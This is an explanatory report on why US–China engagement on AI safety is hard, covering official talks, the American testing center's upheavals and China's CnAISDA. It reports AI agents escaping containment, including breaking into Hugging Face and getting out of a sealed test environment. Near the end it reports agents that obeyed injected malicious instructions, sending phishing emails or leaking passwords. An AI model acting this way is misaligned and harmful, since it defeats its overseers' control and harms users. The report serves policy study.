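# Obstacles to US–China Engagement on AI Safety

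## What would the United States and China talk about, and who would do the talking?

The United States and China are the two main developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have occasionally discussed how to keep it from causing serious harm. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and talks among scholars, companies and former officials Track 2. By the end of 2024 the two governments had held one formal Track 1 meeting on AI, and their presidents had agreed on a few sentences about it. In September 2026 the two countries announced a new AI dialogue. The Business Times called this step pragmatic in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

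In these talks, AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. China and the United States both joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at Bletchley Park in England that November. The declaration uses much the same definition of frontier AI and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern.

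American and Chinese officials could agree on a sentence about AI safety and still have different ideas of what it covers. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, as analysts at Stanford University's DigiChina project pointed out in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Chinese rules of 2023 require safety assessments of chatbots and similar systems, mainly to keep politically sensitive material out of their answers.

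An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models, researches their risks or represents its country on these matters. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley. Ten jurisdictions had one by February 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, while Canada, France and India divided the work among existing organisations. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US center from here on). It is a government body like Britain's, and both test models for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology.

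### How one country's failure reaches the other

The Bletchley governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". A pathogen that someone designs with a model's help can spread across borders. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts on its own through software tools, can reach the same internet once outside its test environment, whichever country built it.

AI systems from both countries escaped containment in 2026. In July, escaped agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used online library of AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sealed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times reported both cases in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese developers also tend to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained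 model. Anyone can then copy and alter them, and no government can recall the copies.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. His warning is limited evidence of a common interest because it could apply to an American attack as well as an American accident, and both governments would want to prevent only the accident. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI from Beijing and Singapore, was more hopeful. He said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

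### Four kinds of engagement

"Engagement" on AI safety can mean at least four activities, which people often run together. They ask for very different amounts of trust.

Exchanging views is the least demanding form of dialogue. Officials explain how they see the risks and what their governments are doing about them. Neither side has to reveal secrets, and if one side turns out to have been insincere, the damage is small.

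Warning each other of incidents is harder. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of a model that then began probing American hospital networks. To warn Washington, Beijing would have to admit the failure, probably before it understood the cause. Washington would have to believe that the probing was an accident and not an attack with a cover story. It would also have to refrain from exploiting the weakness the warning revealed.

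Sharing test methods goes further, because the knowledge has uses besides safety. To find out whether a model can help a novice mount a cyberattack, testers must learn how to get the best performance from it, and a rival could use the same techniques. At Bletchley, governments kept this kind of cooperation to a smaller group. The day after the declaration came out, ten countries and the European Union announced plans to develop shared methods for testing new models and to exchange results where they could do so securely. The group included the United States but not China, as the list in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) shows.

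Agreeing on limits usually demands more of the two governments than other kinds of talks, because each gives up an option and needs some way to check that the other has done the same. Checking is difficult with AI because a trained model is a file, and inspectors cannot use satellites to count files. But a limit can be easy to accept if neither side wanted to cross it.

### The three obstacles

Singer and colleagues were writing about a new Chinese organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and their claim about obstacles concerns that organisation. They wrote that engaging with the United States may be challenging for CnAISDA, and they gave three reasons:

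- uncertainty about the future of the US center
- the Trump administration's emphasis on AI opportunity over safety concerns
- the broader context of hawkish attitudes in both countries

Hawkish here means treating the other country mainly as an adversary to outcompete or contain, and cooperation with it as a likely loss.

This is narrower than a theory of why two governments fail to cooperate. If diplomats do the talking, for instance, what happens to the US center may matter much less. Singer and colleagues also wrote that the prospects for bilateral engagement on catastrophic AI risks "remain limited", so it is fair to apply their three reasons to the governments as well, but doing so goes beyond what they claimed.

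It was also a judgement, not a measurement. They drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents, which are good evidence of how CnAISDA came about but weaker support for a forecast of what Washington would do. They did not rank the three obstacles or estimate how much each one lowered the chance of contact. They also raised a doubt about the Chinese side, that Beijing probably backed CnAISDA more because it wanted a part in global discussions than because it feared catastrophe.

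### China's counterpart

By late 2024 China's lack of an AI safety institute had become conspicuous. That November the US Commerce Department hosted a meeting in San Francisco, the first of an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. The DigiChina analysts could not establish whether the organisers had wanted to exclude China or Beijing had simply been slow to create a body that could join.

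CnAISDA debuted three months later at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), chaired the event and introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies its address and telephone number
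- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which sits under the same ministry

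Several of these already did the sort of work that the British and American institutes do. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes SALAD-Bench, a set of tests from the Shanghai laboratory that checks, among other things, whether a model will help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. CAICT runs a testing platform called Fangsheng, which looks at gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". An American official deciding whether to meet with CnAISDA would notice that CCID, unlike the others, has little to do with AI and has an arm that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues could only guess at its role.

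The people involved are better known than the organisation. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice, although its website did not list her in mid-2025. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated." Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on the same danger.

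It is less clear what CnAISDA can do. Its main function is to represent China abroad, and its secondary one is to advise the government. It does not test models itself. Its founders presented a document in Paris calling for scientific consensus on "red lines" and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human survival, which would involve the most demanding kind of engagement. Yet in mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Fu wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry had given it. An attendee recalled in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* that the official Chinese delegation, under Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile.

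*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers later in 2025, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA, which still had no staff or budget. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, CnAISDA hosted panels with foreign experts, and Chinese companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under its name. DeepSeek, the best-known company behind the original commitments of December 2024, did not renew them.

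A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on testing, safety standards and cross-border cooperation at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from the United States and Britain and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The organisers did not name the Americans or say whether any of them worked for the US government. The meeting shows that CnAISDA can bring foreigners together to discuss test methods, but it is not evidence that anyone has shared one.

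CnAISDA may also have a domestic competitor. Two days before that meeting, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). An analyst had predicted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as Beijing's main AI safety body. But no G7 country has joined, so China still needs something like CnAISDA for contact with Western institutes.

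### Official contact in 2023 and 2024

Official contact before 2025 went through other channels because CnAISDA did not yet exist. A vice minister of science and technology led a Chinese delegation of academics at Bletchley. Two weeks later, on 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) described the purpose of the talks as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. An analyst for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and noted that the leaders had not settled the form or substance of the talks.

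The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The delegates were diplomats and regulators, and neither government listed an AI safety institute among the attendees.

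Each side used the meeting to complain. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Watson did not specify the misuse, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* for the Associated Press, though an American official had told reporters beforehand that Beijing was deploying AI in civilian, military and security fields in ways that undermined American and allied security (South China Morning Post, 2024). The Chinese protested against US "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry and said that the United Nations should lead AI governance. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that translated the Chinese account, the meeting produced very limited consensus and no concrete outcome.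 It was an exchange of views, as the White House had said the day before that it would be.

By the autumn of 2024 each country had also co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. On 16 November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints the two governments' separate accounts, both of which include this statement. The presidents signed no joint document.

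This was formally an agreement on a limit, the first of its kind between the two countries, but it required very little of either. Neither government offered a way to check compliance, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to an AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he defended the agreement as a place to start and said the greater danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on anything in the field. A reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, since it had declined to join a similar statement in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan replied only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and there was one now. He answered "No, obviously not" when another reporter asked whether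 Donald Trump, who would take office in January, had given any assurance that he would carry out the agreement.

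## What has become of the US AI Safety Institute?

The AI safety institute that Donald Trump inherited in January 2025 dated from the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The Biden administration had placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and its initial budget that March was $10 million. By the end of 2024, its consortium of outside organisations had more than 280 members.

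The institute had no power to make a company hand over a model, so it relied on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one while Biden was president. NIST's list of past announcements includes one about a test that the institute's staff ran with their British counterparts before a model's release. The institute also drafted guidelines. Singer and colleagues also mention research on "safety cases", structured arguments in which a developer explains why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

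Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration. The Commerce Department did not announce its own plans for the institute until June.

### The first renaming

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained in its announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The same announcement made national security the standard by which the renamed center would judge commercial AI systems.

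Most of the institute's original work survived. The table compares that work, as described by Singer and colleagues and NIST's past announcements, with the functions listed on the center's own web page under its present name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page dates from November 2026, but ASME's account of the 2025 announcement already includes the review of foreign systems, the coordination with defence and intelligence agencies, and the international role.

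| Area of work | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Biological and cyber capabilities, by agreement with developers | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | Voluntary guidelines for developers | Kept, with security as the stated aim |
| Safety research | Safety cases, among other subjects | No separate function |
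| Foreign models | None that Singer and colleagues mention | Added: rivals' capabilities, backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence |
| International role | Joint tests and other contact with foreign institutes | Kept, with the aims of resisting foreign regulation and securing US dominance of standards |

The center's international role changed most. Staff who once met their foreign counterparts mainly to work out how to test models must now also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The two aims can coexist, and the center still works with its British counterpart. NIST's 2026 news list includes joint work by the two institutes. But countries that want stricter AI rules than Washington's now have a reason to be careful about what they tell the center.

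In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Preventing a catastrophe is at most implicit in the last two.

The change of vocabulary probably overstates the change in daily work. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models behave as their developers intend, was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. Two people familiar with the center said that its testing and research had gone on much as they had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (CAISI is the abbreviation of the center's first new name.)

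### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that officials fired him, while a Wall Street Journal report, carried in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Either way, the decision came from the White House, not the Commerce Department, which houses the center.

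Burns probably lost the job because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in an open feud with the administration at the time. Some officials thought the feud was the reason, and Transformer also attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that gives the same motive. These accounts agree, but they may all come from the same few officials, and none quotes a stated reason from the White House.

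If the explanation is right, it creates a recruiting problem. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is concentrated in a handful of companies, and a candidate who has worked at one of them could fall out of favor if the administration quarrels with that company next.

Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had been an adviser to the Commerce Department's deputy secretary and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. On 20 July a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Fall had resigned but gave no reason. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. That account makes a quarrel less likely than the timing suggests, but it is weak evidence because a department would also say this if there had been a quarrel.

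NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head. He had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and Commerce officials expected to name someone within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent director.

### The halt in public reports

As its directors changed, the center also lost much of its freedom to publish. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements provided for testing models before release, assessing them afterwards and joint research, and that the center had renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's directives. White House officials then told the center to take the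 announcement down while they completed an executive order, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks AI companies to volunteer their advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they give other partners access, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A week later, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Testing inside the government continued.

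The stated reason was therefore temporary and administrative, but some officials saw a dispute over who would control model testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security concerns to carry more weight in the testing, and some of their colleagues resented that the order seemed to give a new group work the center already did. White House advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

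Later events fit a lasting halt better than a temporary one. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported that by early August the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework under the order. If officials had only wanted silence while they worked out the new arrangements, they could have let the center resume then. The Associated Press still described the halt as in force three months later. Officials could answer that the order was not yet fully in effect, since the administration had not disclosed what the framework contained or when companies would start to use it.

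The halt was not complete, however. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, after the halt began, so the assessment did not predate the halt. Officials may have objected mainly to public reports about American models, but one exception is weak evidence for that.

The center has also continued to write guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents escape the operator's control during training or testing. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, co-wrote them. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents go back to work, and notifying the government, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident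 Response Practices*. The center has stopped publishing most of its test results, but the Associated Press overstated this slightly in writing that it had "stopped publishing its research".

Those results are the main loss for outsiders. A security agency can test a model as well as a civilian agency can, perhaps better, but it will usually keep the findings secret. The center's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, and before the halt it could share what it learned with other researchers and the public. Analysts told the Journal that this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

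Transformer pointed out that the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the US center found. This may not reflect the quality of the American testing, because the center could have passed its findings to the companies in private.

The Associated Press reported that members of Congress, whom it did not name, began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In a separate letter to senior administration officials on 3 August, five Senate Democrats complained of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to limiting access to advanced models. The administration had forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days and a testing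 process with a basis in law.

### Ten million dollars and no statute

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, according to the Associated Press. That is the same amount as in March 2024, so inflation has reduced what it can buy.

Transformer's figures from July put the center's 2026 funds higher, at about $15 million, because they include a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. On that count, the British institute had almost six times the money, and it had more than three times the staff. The two comparisons are consistent, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million and only Transformer's counts the loan.

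OpenAI has asked for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger examiner, but OpenAI may prefer the center to national-security officials, who could delay a model they decided was too risky. The center cannot block a release, and OpenAI has worked with it since the Biden years.

Congress has not written the center's duties into law, so Lutnick was able to rename it and change its mission without a vote, and a later secretary could close it. No one in the government has to act on its test results.

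The center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decisions about Anthropic's models in 2026. Its staff appear to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities and met with the company. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, it came out of a contest to influence the president among Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

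Other plans left out the center. A June national-security memorandum from the White House mentions security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies that had developed it, according to CNBC reporting cited by PYMNTS.

Members of the House of Representatives have drafted two bills that would change the center's position:

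- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.
- The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, would authorise $100 million. It would move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies.

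The House Science Committee worked through the first bill in the last week of June. Supporters wanted it to authorise more than $20 million, but under House rules a bill cannot exceed a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets. The second bill was still a discussion draft in July. It had little chance of passing in the current Congress because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, so its drafters were trying to pass parts of it separately.

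Some members have talked about moving the center to another department, such as Energy or State. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, so its officials may not want to hear that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, and the State Department has diplomats. The choice of department would affect who attends talks with a foreign government and how much they may disclose. In July, discussions of a move were still preliminary.

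A statute would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But Congress could set the center's duties and budget and still leave the White House free to ignore its findings.

### An informal line to the White House

The center changed its name again in the autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to use the new term, or SI, in official communications and in documents that do not depend on a statute, according to Executive Gov. The term does not imply a system smarter than people. By 30 September the agency had retitled its general page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), although the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

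This renaming mattered far less than the first. Under the center's previous name, its mission began with a promise to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems, according to the text reproduced in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The sentence on the current page is identical except that "SI" replaces "AI".

A change in whom the staff report to would matter more. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations and said they were continuing. Both withheld their names to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

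The arrangement is plausible but not well established. The word "informally" matters because the center remains part of NIST on paper, and an informal arrangement leaves few documents for a congressional committee to request.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, was more worried about secrecy. He noted that Trump had put his director of national intelligence in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, and said that treating model safety as a national security matter would push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

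Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing was for when Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting private evaluators to check their safety practices. One answer is that government testing is more independent, because a company can restrict a private evaluator's access or end the arrangement. But the center is only partly protected from this, since it also depends on voluntary agreements with companies.

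The opposing view is that closeness to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer judged the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart, although neither has regulatory powers. Its access to the prime minister has evidently not stopped American companies from including its findings in the reports they publish.

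The American record so far favors the critics. The White House removed one director and helped stop the public reports before anyone described a new reporting line, so it could already overrule the center. The center saw no visible increase in funding from those interventions and did not gain a leading role in the year's main decisions. A formal place in the White House's plans might still change that, particularly if it came with a permanent director whom the president trusted.

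There was little outward sign of such a change by 24 November, when the latest news on the center's NIST page was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

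## Does engagement with China depend on the US center?

The US center's troubles matter for relations with China only if the center had a role in those relations. Singer and colleagues thought it did, because CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, including to institutes like the American one.

They did not explain their reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. Two governments can compare how they test AI models only if each sends people who know how to test one. Those people need permission to discuss their work with a rival, and they have to stay in their jobs long enough for later meetings. The center was the obvious place in Washington to find them. Its staff still have the knowledge, but the center keeps losing directors and may answer informally to the White House, so it can promise little about whether they will be allowed to talk or will stay in their jobs, and CnAISDA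 would have no US counterpart.

This argument holds only if the center was becoming China's counterpart, and there is little sign that it was. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society analysis written before the 2026 talks began, says that US officials, including the center's own, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings where Chinese experts were present. If that is right, the upheavals of 2026 removed a potential counterpart rather than one already working with China.

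### When talks need testers

Of the forms of engagement considered here, only comparing test methods clearly requires people who run tests. Diplomats can exchange views on AI without them, and presidents can agree that humans should control nuclear weapons. Sending a warning about an incident mainly requires someone with the authority to send it, though technical staff would have to work out what had happened.

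The Asia Society argues more broadly that the 2024 Geneva channel ended with the change of president mainly because generalists from the National Security Council and the diplomatic service had staffed it, rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. This is hard to establish from one case, since a new administration that disliked its predecessor's AI policy might have dropped the channel regardless of who staffed it. But the center survived the same transition with most of its testing intact, which is some reason to think a technical body lasts longer than a delegation.

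### Expertise and authority in Washington

The Asia Society's main idea is that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people with power know little about testing frontier models and the experts have little power. The table, which draws on the same analysis, sorts the main agencies by what they do.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | The US center; the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks | Several CnAISDA members, including the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy and CAICT |
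| Regulating AI services | No agency with specific powers over frontier models | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| National security | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); the National Cyber Director | The ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
| Industrial policy | The Commerce Department; the White House science office | The industry ministry; the National Development and Reform Commission |
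| Talks with other governments | The Treasury and State departments | The foreign and commerce ministries |

The center has the government's largest group of frontier-model testers and is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce also runs export controls, so Chinese experts who met the center's staff would be dealing with the department that decides which American technology China may buy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs the talks with China, which grew out of the trade negotiations Trump had already assigned him. He also has a formal role in testing AI models. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in a June 2026 executive order to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Those agencies decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when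 to share the results with developers and researchers. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone who wanted to take part.

The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be well suited to talks about military AI, but less so to talks about how companies test and release commercial products. Seth Center helped lead the Geneva delegation as a special envoy, a position that did not outlast the Biden administration.

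The NSA has a great deal of AI expertise and more bureaucratic weight than the other cyber agencies, but as a spy agency it is an unlikely choice for early meetings with Beijing. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

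Outside the cyber agencies, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject for early technical talks because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. But American officials would have to declassify any material before showing it to anyone from China.

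### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office as leaders, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

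The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how the government handles reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. That could matter for China, because the US government can only warn Beijing about American accidents it knows of.

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, although he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that the United States could deal with AI's risks better if it led in the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Given that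 view, he might accept talks with China, but probably not anything that slowed American companies.

In principle the Force could narrow the gap between expertise and authority, because it reports directly to the president and can draw on the intelligence agencies. But it has no regulatory power of its own, as VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* points out, and none of its four named leaders comes from Commerce, Treasury or State. Clayton would also be an awkward counterpart, because a Chinese official who told him about a weakness in a Chinese model would be telling the head of American intelligence.

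### Expertise and authority in Beijing

China has no single agency responsible for AI safety either. The Cyberspace Administration is the closest thing it has to an AI regulator. Developers must register their generative AI services with it, and it oversees their safety assessments. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why those assessments concentrate on political content. The industry ministry handles technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centers and investment. The Asia Society considers none of them a specialist in frontier risks.

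The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other ministries. It relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua. The Commerce Ministry has more leverage through its own export controls, but higher-ranking bodies can overrule it. American negotiators could therefore reach an understanding with Chinese diplomats that the security services or the planners never accepted. More depends on a few senior leaders, such as Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. Another is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees the trade negotiations that Bessent leads on the American side.

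Most of the technical knowledge is in institutes, several of which are CnAISDA members. The Shanghai laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI in July 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has long worked with foreign scientists, but the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2025. American exporters need a licence to supply organisations on that list, and an official would hesitate to invite one of them to exchange findings.

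China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is another possible partner, though it is not a CnAISDA member. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. TC260's record on testing is less encouraging. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes a technical standard for testing chatbot outputs. An early draft mentioned AI deception and biological weapons, but when officials began turning the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft of the national standard left out such long-term risks.

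Even with a secure budget and a respected director, the US center would have no equivalent Chinese agency to meet. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with Chinese AI companies, but its members are less closely involved in those companies' testing than the center's staff are in American companies' testing. They also seem to lack the center's links to government cyber and biosecurity experts. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to give a few of these institutes real authority. Until then, testers from the Shanghai laboratory could learn something from testers in Washington, but neither group could commit its government.

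### The center's tests of Chinese models

Engagement would face another difficulty even if both countries had strong technical agencies. The US center tests Chinese models as a possible threat to the United States, because the Trump administration directed it in the 2025 AI Action Plan to study them and publish the results.

The center published its first large evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. Its staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

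- The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the gap was widest.
- One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less money. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.
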